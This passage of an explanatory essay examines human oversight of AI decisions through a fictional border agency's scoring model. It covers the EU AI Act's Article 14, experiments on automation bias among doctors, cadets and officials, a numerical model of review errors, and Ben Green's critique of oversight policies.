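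If the program sends no questions to a human and nobody can intervene, the human is out of the loop, as when the border agency's system lets 39,940 passengers through unexamined. Chiodo and colleagues define three classes. In the notation below, *x* is the case and *h* is the human, who receives a question and returns an answer.

- *Trivial monitoring*: the program asks questions, but none is a real query. Its output is *F*(*x*), a fixed function of the case, and the human can only let it through or stop it. The operator of the US Army's C-RAM gun, who can veto a shot but not redirect it, is in this position.
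- *Endpoint action*: the program asks exactly one real query and stops, with the answer as its output. The result is *h*(*g*(*x*)), where *g*(*x*) is whatever the program prepares for the human. At the border, *g*(*x*) is the one-page summary, and the official chooses detention, an interview or admission. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- *Involved interaction*: the program asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and each question can depend on earlier answers. An analyst might tell the model that a shared phone number belongs to a hotel, get a revised score, ask what still drives it, and then supply the engineer's work history. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

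Chiodo and colleagues rank a Turing reduction, in which a program can query a person repeatedly, as stronger than a many-one reduction, in which it queries them once at the end. Computer scientists usually call the Turing reduction weaker, because every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction but not the reverse. Chiodo and colleagues reverse the ranking because they hold the human fixed, and with the same person as oracle, a program can solve more problems if it can make repeated queries. To solve those extra problems with a single query, the agency would generally need a more capable person. Chiodo and colleagues therefore favour involved interaction, which also gives the human more chances to notice a mistake before the output is final.

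Asking more questions does not always give the human more influence. A fixed list of twenty yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to one choice from 2^20, or 1,048,576, options. Chiodo and colleagues point out that no human could manage the single long list, so mathematically equivalent arrangements can be completely different in practice.

Under the rule about stopping, an official who can only approve or refuse a proposed detention is a trivial monitor, because there is only one possible output. Yet refusal is the answer that matters most to the engineer. The class also depends on how the agency describes the outputs. If it records "detain" and "admit" as two possible decisions, the same official is choosing between two outputs and moves up to endpoint action, although the job hasn't changed. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a person who can only stop a process may have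 a crucial safety role, but their ranking doesn't account for that role.

The definitions also leave out what the human knows. Chiodo and colleagues say the SCHUFA case, in which banks relied on a credit agency's score, looked like endpoint action but was really trivial monitoring, because the lender's staff considered only the score and a machine could easily have done the same. This doesn't follow from the definition, though it is a sensible criticism of the bank. A clerk who always follows the score could still have answered differently, so the query was real. The clerk lacked either the information or the inclination to do so, and the mathematics doesn't represent either one.

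For this reason, Chiodo and colleagues combine the classes with a list of ways that oversight fails. One of their cases is the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, which they class as endpoint action. An ordinary alarm, not an AI system, alerted the monitoring office without giving the fire's exact location, and people had to decide how to respond. An employee on his third day in the job, working unsupervised, phoned a guard, who got lost and climbed to the attic of the building next door. The employee then rang his manager, who didn't pick up. Somebody called the fire brigade more than thirty minutes after the alarm. Almost everything depended on people's responses, so by the formal measure they had plenty of influence, but they lacked the exact location, adequate training and, it seems, the confidence or authority to call the brigade themselves.

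Involved interaction has a drawback too, because when each answer changes the next question, it becomes hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the program caused a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues doubt that even a full log would always show which of them caused it.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many that police and border agencies use, though the Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, paragraph 1 requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. Paragraph 2 sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy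 and context. The provider (the system's supplier) can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation using it) to implement, or do both.

Paragraph 4 is the most detailed. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
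- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Sterz and colleagues match points (a) and (c) with epistemic access, and points (d) and (e) with causal power and self-control. Point (b) concerns both knowledge and self-control. They find little direct equivalent for fitting intentions, because the law deals with what people do rather than what they want, although its penalties give organisations a reason to care. Article 26 also requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act therefore requires that overseers be able to refuse a bad output, but does little to ensure that they would.

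Sterz and colleagues also note that paragraph 4 covers the interpretation of outputs but doesn't mention inputs. The border official may know exactly what a score of 83 means and still not know that the "shared contact" was a hotel's front desk. A lawyer could perhaps stretch point (a) to cover inputs, since a database without employment records limits what the system can do. But it would be safer if the law said that overseers must be able to see the inputs.

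Paragraph 5 adds a check for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database to identify a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Both may belong to the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to the Act's explanatory recital as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

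How much a second checker helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But when a face recognition system proposes the wrong person, it is usually because the two faces look alike, and a resemblance that fools one checker will often fool the other. The true figure is probably between one in a hundred and one in ten. Having two checkers can also make each less careful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* applied its framework to hiring and found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers.

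The two-person rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. Police and border agencies are the most obvious users of remote biometric identification, so the exception could remove the second checker from many of the cases with the most serious consequences.

#### When the duties apply

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This amendment is separate from the Digital Omnibus proposal on data protection.

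The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include border control, remote biometric identification and, as National Law Review notes, law enforcement. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Systems already in use have longer to comply. In general, the Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant start date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The grace period depends on when the first unit of a model entered the market or service, so an agency could install more units of an old model in 2029 without having to meet the new requirements until 2030. AI components of the EU's own large databases for borders, visas and criminal records have until 31 December 2030 if they are in service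 before 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*.

If the fictional border agency is in the EU and already uses its scoring model, it may have until August 2030 to comply with Article 14. A redesign after December 2027 would end the grace period. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 would send many more passengers to the analyst, but it is less clear whether this would count as a significant design change.

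The same amendment weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people working with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stricter Article 26 duty for overseers of high-risk systems remains, but it has been postponed along with Article 14.

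### Three reviewers

Three people at the border agency show where these accounts disagree. A *bound analyst* has read the engineer's whole file and knows about the hotel, but must forward every case that scores above 80 and can add only a note, which nobody has to read. A *one-page official* can choose detention, an interview or admission, but sees only the system's summary and cannot get the records. A *hurried analyst* can see everything and dismiss any alert, but the manager ranks analysts by how many files they close. Dismissing an alert also takes longer than escalating it, because it requires a written explanation rather than one click.

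| Account | Bound analyst | One-page official | Hurried analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | Lacks causal power | Lacks epistemic access | May lack fitting intentions, or epistemic access if time is too short |
| *Keeping an Eye on AI* | Lacks permission, or has no feasible way to intervene | Lacks available information | Less willing to intervene, and intervening costs more |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking fails | Tracking fails; tracing may succeed through someone else | Tracking fails if speed outweighs the facts of the case |
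| Chiodo and colleagues | Out of the loop | Endpoint action | Same class as without the target |
| AI Act | Fails point (d), or the deployer's duty to give authority | May fail point (a) | May well comply |

Under all the accounts, the bound analyst's oversight is not meaningful. But tracing alone might let the agency name this analyst as the person who understood the system, even though the analyst could not use that understanding to change anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven need the tracking condition to prevent that.

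The accounts disagree most about the official who reads only a one-page summary. Under the formal account, this official ranks above anyone who has read the entire file but can only stop the process. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would find that the summary has cut the decision off from the facts, although a developer or manager who understands the system could satisfy their tracing condition in the official's place. Sterz and colleagues would call the official ineffective, which seems right here because the official cannot discover that the summary is misleading.

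The hurried analyst is harder to classify because the answer depends on how demanding the target is. If the target allows only four minutes per file, the analyst can't learn enough and lacks epistemic access. If it allows forty minutes but rewards people who finish in ten, the analyst could do the work properly but has a reason not to. Under the formula, the analyst in the second case is morally responsible but ineffective. That is uncomfortable when the manager designed the incentive, although Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility. They also warn that overseers may stop overriding outputs if they have to file a report each time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly warns against productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance.

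Tracking better explains the hurried analyst's problem because it identifies how the work is organized as the cause. A more conscientious replacement would face the same ranking and the same extra paperwork for dismissing an alert. The AI Act helps least here, since the software can provide everything listed in paragraph 4 while the manager's target discourages anyone from using it. An agency could at least require a written reason for escalating an alert as well as for dismissing one.

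One person may not have to meet every condition. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness for an individual, though they say their definition of responsibility could be adapted to groups. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already allow for a chain of people. The analyst knows about the hotel but cannot stop the engineer's detention, while the official who sees only one page can refuse to order it. Together they have the knowledge and the power to prevent the mistake, provided that the official's page includes the analyst's note.

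## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Automation bias can lead an overseer who has the whole file, enough time and the authority to refuse to approve a wrong output anyway. For example, the border analyst might find out that the engineer's "shared contact" is a hotel's front desk, but still escalate the case because of the score of 83.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong output despite evidence against it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alert. For example, a pilot might let an aircraft drift off its planned altitude because the autopilot gave no warning, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

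*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts a reviewer's failure to catch a machine's mistake as bias only if the reviewer had contrary evidence within reach. The official who sees only one page cannot know that there were just two phone calls, so signing it is a mistake but not a biased one. The paper also excludes people whose workload leaves no time to check. These exclusions affect the choice of remedy, because a warning about automation bias won't give the official the phone records. Where the evidence is available, the paper separates people who never look at it, whose failure it compares to negligence, from people who look and defer to the machine anyway. It focuses on the second group, who have handed over a judgment that was theirs to make.

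Some people reject good advice from machines, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Air defence crews have killed people both by trusting a system that was wrong and by rejecting one that was right. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews followed their system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong, and shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Telling crews to trust their systems less might have helped the Patriot crews but would have been dangerous on the Vincennes.

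People can also do both, depending on what the output says. In selective adherence, they follow advice when it fits a stereotype and doubt it when it doesn't. An analyst who already suspects foreign workers might accept the engineer's 83 at once but double-check the same score for a retired judge. The analyst's overall rate of agreement could still look normal. The problem doesn't require prejudice, since agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people examine its reasoning less, according to research that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) summarises.

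### Doctors and planted errors

Some of the clearest recent experiments on people reviewing language-model outputs come from medicine, where researchers can plant an error and know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

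The researchers inserted errors into three of the six suggestions given to half the physicians. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases with the flawed suggestions and 90.5 per cent with the others.

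Automation bias, the trial's explanation for the gap, is probably only part of the cause. The comparison group had correct advice, so the physicians with flawed suggestions were missing useful help as well as being misled. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects. An earlier simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did measure accuracy without AI advice. Wrong advice pushed accuracy well below that level, so some participants must have given up correct answers.

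The effect was even larger in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

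Results from ordinary practice are more mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's report on the patient before the consultation. When the researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes who had received a report, they did little better than guessing. This is decent evidence that the doctors didn't copy the reports wholesale. It doesn't show that they would have caught a serious error, because nobody planted any errors and some doctors may have ignored the reports.

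In scientific publishing, errors that are easy to check can still get through when nobody thinks to check them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) tracks citations that match no known work across four large collections, and treats their increase since language models arrived as a sign of invented references. An author or editor can usually look up a reference in a minute or two, yet invented ones have entered the scientific record.

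### Officials and soldiers

There are fewer experiments with government staff. One of the best is *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at Colorado's labour department, which decides claims for unemployment benefit. A language model suggested topics for follow-up, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift, and drafted questions for the claimant or employer, which adjudicators could edit or delete. The trial used past claims, and a quality-assurance team graded the results.

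The adjudicators liked the tool, and their work with it was much better than the department's historical record, but a control group without it did equally well. Both groups may have done better because people take more care in a trial than on a normal working day. The tool saved no time, though it may have made different adjudicators' work more consistent. An agency that had relied on staff opinion and a comparison with its historical record would have concluded that the AI worked.

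In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets had seven or ten seconds per aircraft. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under who had done the same task in 2022.

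In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. The advice was right in about half of those rounds. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. This is doubtful, because the AI gave correct advice in only about half of the rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine-tenths of it. The figure probably includes many cadets who were right from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

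The cadets' advantage over civilians is more convincing, though military education may not be the cause. Cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, identifying 77 per cent correctly in practice rounds, while civilians managed 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have a fairly good reason to take advice. However, the cadets' advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. Cadets also took account of how well the adviser had been tested, switching in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it had "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6 per cent when testing was incomplete. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them.

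#### What the earlier studies found

The civilians came from an earlier and much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who have learned a little.

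But their measure counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the curve shows how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them. The West Point study separated the two and found that knowing more about AI did not predict whether someone followed wrong advice, although the analysis tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curved relationship.

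Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers. People followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, they followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert. This pattern did not appear in the third, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on Dutch families had made officials more careful.

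In a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some worked alone. Others got advice from a working prediction model, either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

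The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more money by always following the AI. Yet the generic AI's weak influence was enough to shift them from somewhat favouring women, as they did when working alone, to favouring men. An agency therefore can't infer from frequent disagreement that its reviewers have protected anyone from a biased system.

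Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, but their results support a weaker claim. Personal preferences affected choices about as much with either AI as with none. The fair AI therefore did not remove people's prejudices, but neither AI seems to have strengthened them. Selective adherence is plausible and important, but these studies do not establish how common it is among officials.

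The usual reference on whether people and AI do better together is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This is a problem for oversight, since agencies often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff. A lack of improvement can also go unnoticed, as in the Colorado trial, where neither the staff nor a comparison with past work revealed that the combination had gained nothing.

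### How close this is to security work

The aircraft task is the closest of these experiments to security work, but it is still quite different. A cadet had a few seconds and a visual guide that gave the correct answer, whereas the border analyst has forty minutes and may never learn whether the engineer was a smuggler. Without feedback, reviewers can't easily learn which outputs to distrust. The professionals in the European experiment also complained about the lack of feedback.

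Researchers also make errors unrealistically common, because they need results from a small number of people. The mammogram suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, and the planted ChatGPT errors affected half. An analyst whose system is wrong once in 200 cases will get used to agreeing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) cites a finding that workers often reduce their effort as AI tools improve. The experiments may therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

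Other differences point the opposite way. Real analysts know their subject, can phone someone to check, and may have to defend their decision later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. But accountability may also push analysts to follow the machine, because they can point to the score if they escalate an innocent engineer but will have to explain themselves to an inquiry if they dismiss an alert about a real smuggler.

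Most of these experiments also leave out errors of omission. The West Point study couldn't measure them, because cadets without advice had no chance to revise their answers. This is a serious gap for an agency that examines sixty passengers and lets 39,940 through. The experiments give good reason to expect that reviewers will miss some errors they could have caught, but they can't show whether the border agency's analyst catches 20 per cent of such errors or 80 per cent.

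### A thousand outputs

A reviewer can also introduce errors by overturning correct outputs. Suppose the border system recommends detaining 1,000 people and is wrong about 50 of them, an optimistic error rate. A reviewer catches 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations, or 20, and misses 30, but also overturns 2 per cent of the 950 correct ones, or 19. The total is 49 errors, compared with 50 without review.

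In general, let *W* be the number of wrong outputs and *R* the number of right ones. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones and overturns a share *f* of the right ones, the number of errors left is

*W*(1 − *c*) + *R f*.

Review reduces the total number of errors only if it corrects more errors (*cW*) than it introduces (*fR*), which means *c*/*f* must be greater than *R*/*W*. Here *c*/*f* is 40/2, or 20, and *R*/*W* is 950/50, or 19, so review helps only slightly. The table shows how many errors remain at other rates.

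| Wrong outputs caught | No right outputs overturned | 2% overturned | 4% overturned | 6% overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 59 | 78 | 97 |
| 40% | 30 | 49 | 68 | 87 |
| 80% | 10 | 29 | 48 | 67 |
| 100% | 0 | 19 | 38 | 57 |

The mammogram experiment suggests that the first two rows are realistic. Its least experienced readers were right in about 20 per cent of the misleading cases, and its most experienced in about 45 per cent. The last column shows that a reviewer who catches every error can still make things worse. Small changes in *f* matter a lot because there are so many right outputs. Reducing wrongful overturning from 2 to 1 per cent removes 9.5 errors. To remove as many by catching more mistakes, the reviewer would have to catch 59 per cent of them instead of 40 per cent.

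Whether review reduces errors depends just as much on how often the system is wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the original reviewer misses 120 errors and adds 16, which cuts the total by about a third, to 136. If only 10 are wrong, the same reviewer, working the same way, misses 6 and adds about 20, which raises the total from 10 to about 26.

An agency may end up with fewer errors if it chooses which outputs to review. Suppose the system can mark 200 of its outputs as uncertain, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. A reviewer with the original rates who checks only those 200 will catch 12 errors and add about 3, leaving about 41. That is better than reviewing all 1,000, and it takes a fifth of the work. However, nobody checks the outputs containing the other 20 errors, because the system did not mark them as uncertain.

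This calculation treats every error as equally bad. In the original example, review kept 20 innocent people out of detention and let 19 smugglers go. If a wrongful detention is five times as bad as a missed smuggler, review reduces the harm from 250 units to 169 and is worth keeping. With the opposite weighting, review does more harm than good. The calculation also leaves out smugglers the system never flagged.

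### Which remedies work

An agency can require reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that this reduces over-reliance. The border analyst's file instead opens with the sentence about "courier activity". It could hide that sentence and the score until the analyst has read the records and written a conclusion.

The aircraft experiments already included this remedy, since everyone answered before seeing any advice. The cadets' 8.3 per cent is therefore probably lower than it would have been if they had seen the AI's advice first. The remedy's drawback is that the analyst has to do the full job on every file, so the AI saves little time.

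**Training.** In the Pakistani trial, physicians were still susceptible to planted errors after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped. The West Point evidence is also only suggestive, because people weren't assigned to the academy at random. Professional experience may protect people more than a course about AI does. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training were much less susceptible to misleading AI risk estimates, according to *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, though the sample was very small. Horowitz and Kahn's curve raises the possibility that a short course could make beginners trust AI more.

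**Explanations.** An explanation can make a wrong output more persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task unaided. The explanation "Shared contact with suspect" makes the engineer's score sound worse. If the system showed the phone number, the two calls and the hotel's directory entry, the analyst could find the problem in seconds.

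*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a second medical trial, in which 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw warnings, which consisted of the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light colour for each suggestion, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

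This is encouraging, and the method is cheap to run. But the warning is itself an AI output, so a false all-clear could make a bad suggestion harder to reject. Models can also miss the same information. If the border database has no employment records, running three more models on it won't reveal that the engineer repairs phone masts.

Airport security services have long inserted fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. An agency could similarly plant errors in AI outputs. The medical trials planted errors only to measure reviewers' performance, so they don't show whether doing so would make reviewers more vigilant.

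Measurement alone would be valuable, since the border agency otherwise has no idea of its own *c*. It would need a fair number of tests, because if an analyst caught 20 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 54 per cent. The agency would also have to include correct outputs with known answers to estimate *f*, and keep details of fictional smugglers out of real people's files.

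Whether a second reviewer reduces errors depends on whether either reviewer can overturn a recommendation alone or both must agree. This example assumes that both reviewers have the original rates and make mistakes independently. If either can overturn a recommendation, they catch 64 per cent of the wrong ones but also reject nearly 4 per cent of the right ones, leaving about 56 errors, which is more than with no review. If both must agree, they catch only 16 per cent of the wrong ones but reject almost none of the right ones, leaving about 42 errors.

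The more permissive rule protects more innocent people from detention, but the stricter one produces fewer errors overall. The more often the two reviewers make the same mistakes, as people checking look-alike faces do, the closer the error count under each rule comes to the 49 left by one reviewer.

The machine could also be the second reviewer. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that when researchers used language models to check their own decisions about which studies to include in literature reviews, the models flagged mistakes that would have left relevant evidence out. The paper does not measure the overall effect. This order is appealing because the person has already formed a view before the machine checks it, but a human still has to decide whether the machine's objection is sound.

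### Ben Green's argument

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that better reviewers would not solve the main problem. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Governments allow algorithms into high-stakes decisions on the condition that a person oversees them. Green examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.
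2. The condition protects people only if overseers can recognise bad outputs and make up for what the algorithm leaves out.
3. People cannot do this reliably. They follow wrong advice and override right advice, and neither explanations nor training fixes the problem.
4. The policies therefore make flawed systems acceptable without making them any better.
5. When such a system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

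For the third step, Green cites police in London who judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and who were harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same score. He thinks even careful reviewers would struggle, because agencies adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which can be harder than making the predictions.

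Green's main example of the fourth step is *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score has no purpose if it can't change any sentence, and that the court's worries about errors and bias still apply if it can.

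For the fifth step, he describes how police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong face recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", but had also said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, investigators had to reject 24 of every 25 matches, and the department's leaders had given them that tool.

#### The institutional alternative

Green wants agencies to prove that an oversight arrangement works before they use it. He doesn't want to remove people and let algorithms decide alone. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate. Green would forbid some uses, including police face recognition, however accurate the system was.

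For other uses, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. In the two mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

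The agency would have to test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. It would also have to monitor overrides after adoption. In a second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's case and could reject it. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which presents the Commission's experiment, similarly recommends moving from individual oversight to a wider system that monitors outcomes.

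#### How strong the argument is

The third step is the most open to challenge, because an unreliable safeguard can still be worth having. A reviewer who misses 60 per cent of errors but almost never overturns a correct output would remove nearly 20 of the 50 errors in the earlier example. Green's evidence that people often override algorithms for bad reasons is more damaging to the case for human review than his evidence that they miss mistakes, because frequent wrongful overrides can cancel the benefit entirely.

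Newer research also suggests that some people are better than others at reviewing a machine's advice. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges in one trial followed a pretrial algorithm's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and cites a 2025 finding that some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received. These results weaken any claim that review is bound to fail, but they don't refute Green, who calls the upper limit of human oversight an open question. They also make his demand for testing more useful, since an agency would want to know which of its staff are good reviewers.

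A defender of the policies could also say that Green should compare algorithms plus reviewers with unaided officials, who also make plenty of mistakes. *Man and machine* describes an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which people with algorithmic advice made better predictions than people without it, though worse ones than the algorithm alone. If the realistic alternative is an unaided official, a flawed algorithm with a mediocre reviewer may be an improvement. This is a good reply where the goal is accurate prediction, but a weaker one where the objection is to the practice itself, such as mass face recognition, because fewer errors would not answer that objection.

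The institutional alternative has a similar weakness to the one Green finds in human oversight. A city council reviewing a report on a system also can't easily check it, and may approve whatever it receives, particularly if the agency wrote the report and chose the tests. Still, the council decides once about a whole system, can take months to do so, and can hire experts, while the border analyst has forty minutes for each file.

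Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for intelligence and border agencies. They can't publish the details that Green's second stage would need, and a closed committee would provide much less of the democratic approval he wants. But his first stage doesn't require publication. Colorado's labour department and its academic partners tested their tool on past claims inside a secure system, without exporting claimants' records, and found no gain in quality or speed. The border agency could run the same kind of trial on old cases where it has since established the truth, showing the score to only one of two groups of analysts.

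## Who may accept the risk

The border agency could estimate how often its model and its analysts make mistakes by running a trial on old cases. It would still have to decide whether those error rates are low enough to start detaining people. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, review was worth keeping if a wrongful detention was five times as bad as a missed smuggler, but did more harm than good if those weights were reversed. Somebody has to choose the weights, because no experiment can determine them.

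Risk acceptance is the decision to take on a risk, while risk assessment is estimating how likely and how serious a harm is, which scoring models do routinely. GovCIO Media conflates the two when it reports, paraphrasing the CIA's Lakshmi Raman, that "risk assessments" remain firmly in human hands. That can't be true of any agency that uses a scoring model. Raman's quoted words make a more defensible claim, because they are about who is "taking on the risk".

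### Can a machine accept a risk?

The case against letting a model accept the risk starts with the harms, which fall on different people. The engineer would lose a job and a home, while a smuggler's customers might kill someone. Past data can show how often each happens, but not how much one matters compared with the other. Accepting the risk also takes authority. A legislature gives particular officials the power to detain people, and a passer-by who correctly judges that detaining the engineer is worthwhile still has no right to do it. Finally, the public should be able to question, overrule or dismiss whoever takes risks on its behalf. A model can't hold an office or be dismissed from one, so it can only recommend that somebody accept the risk.

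The point about comparing harms is the weakest part of this argument. A language model will readily estimate how many wrongful detentions are as bad as one missed smuggler, and its answers might be more consistent than a tired official's. Authority is a stronger ground, but it comes from law, and a legislature could authorize a system to detain people. The legislature would then have accepted the risk of what the system did. The argument therefore shows that some person or body must accept the risk of using the system, but not that a person must review each case.

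Fixed rules already settle many cases without anyone reviewing them. An airport metal detector lets through anyone carrying less than a set amount of metal. The border agency lets 39,940 passengers a week through because they score below 80. If a fixed cutoff can settle whether to accept the risk that one of them is a smuggler, it is hard to see why a model couldn't.

Whoever sets a cutoff score can accept the risk for everyone it covers, much as an official who raises a speed limit accepts some extra deaths without knowing whose they will be. They can do so only if they have the authority to set the cutoff, know roughly what errors it will produce, and can change it later. The border agency's manager chose 80 to suit one analyst's working hours. If the manager never asked how many smugglers score below 80, nobody has accepted the risk of missing them.

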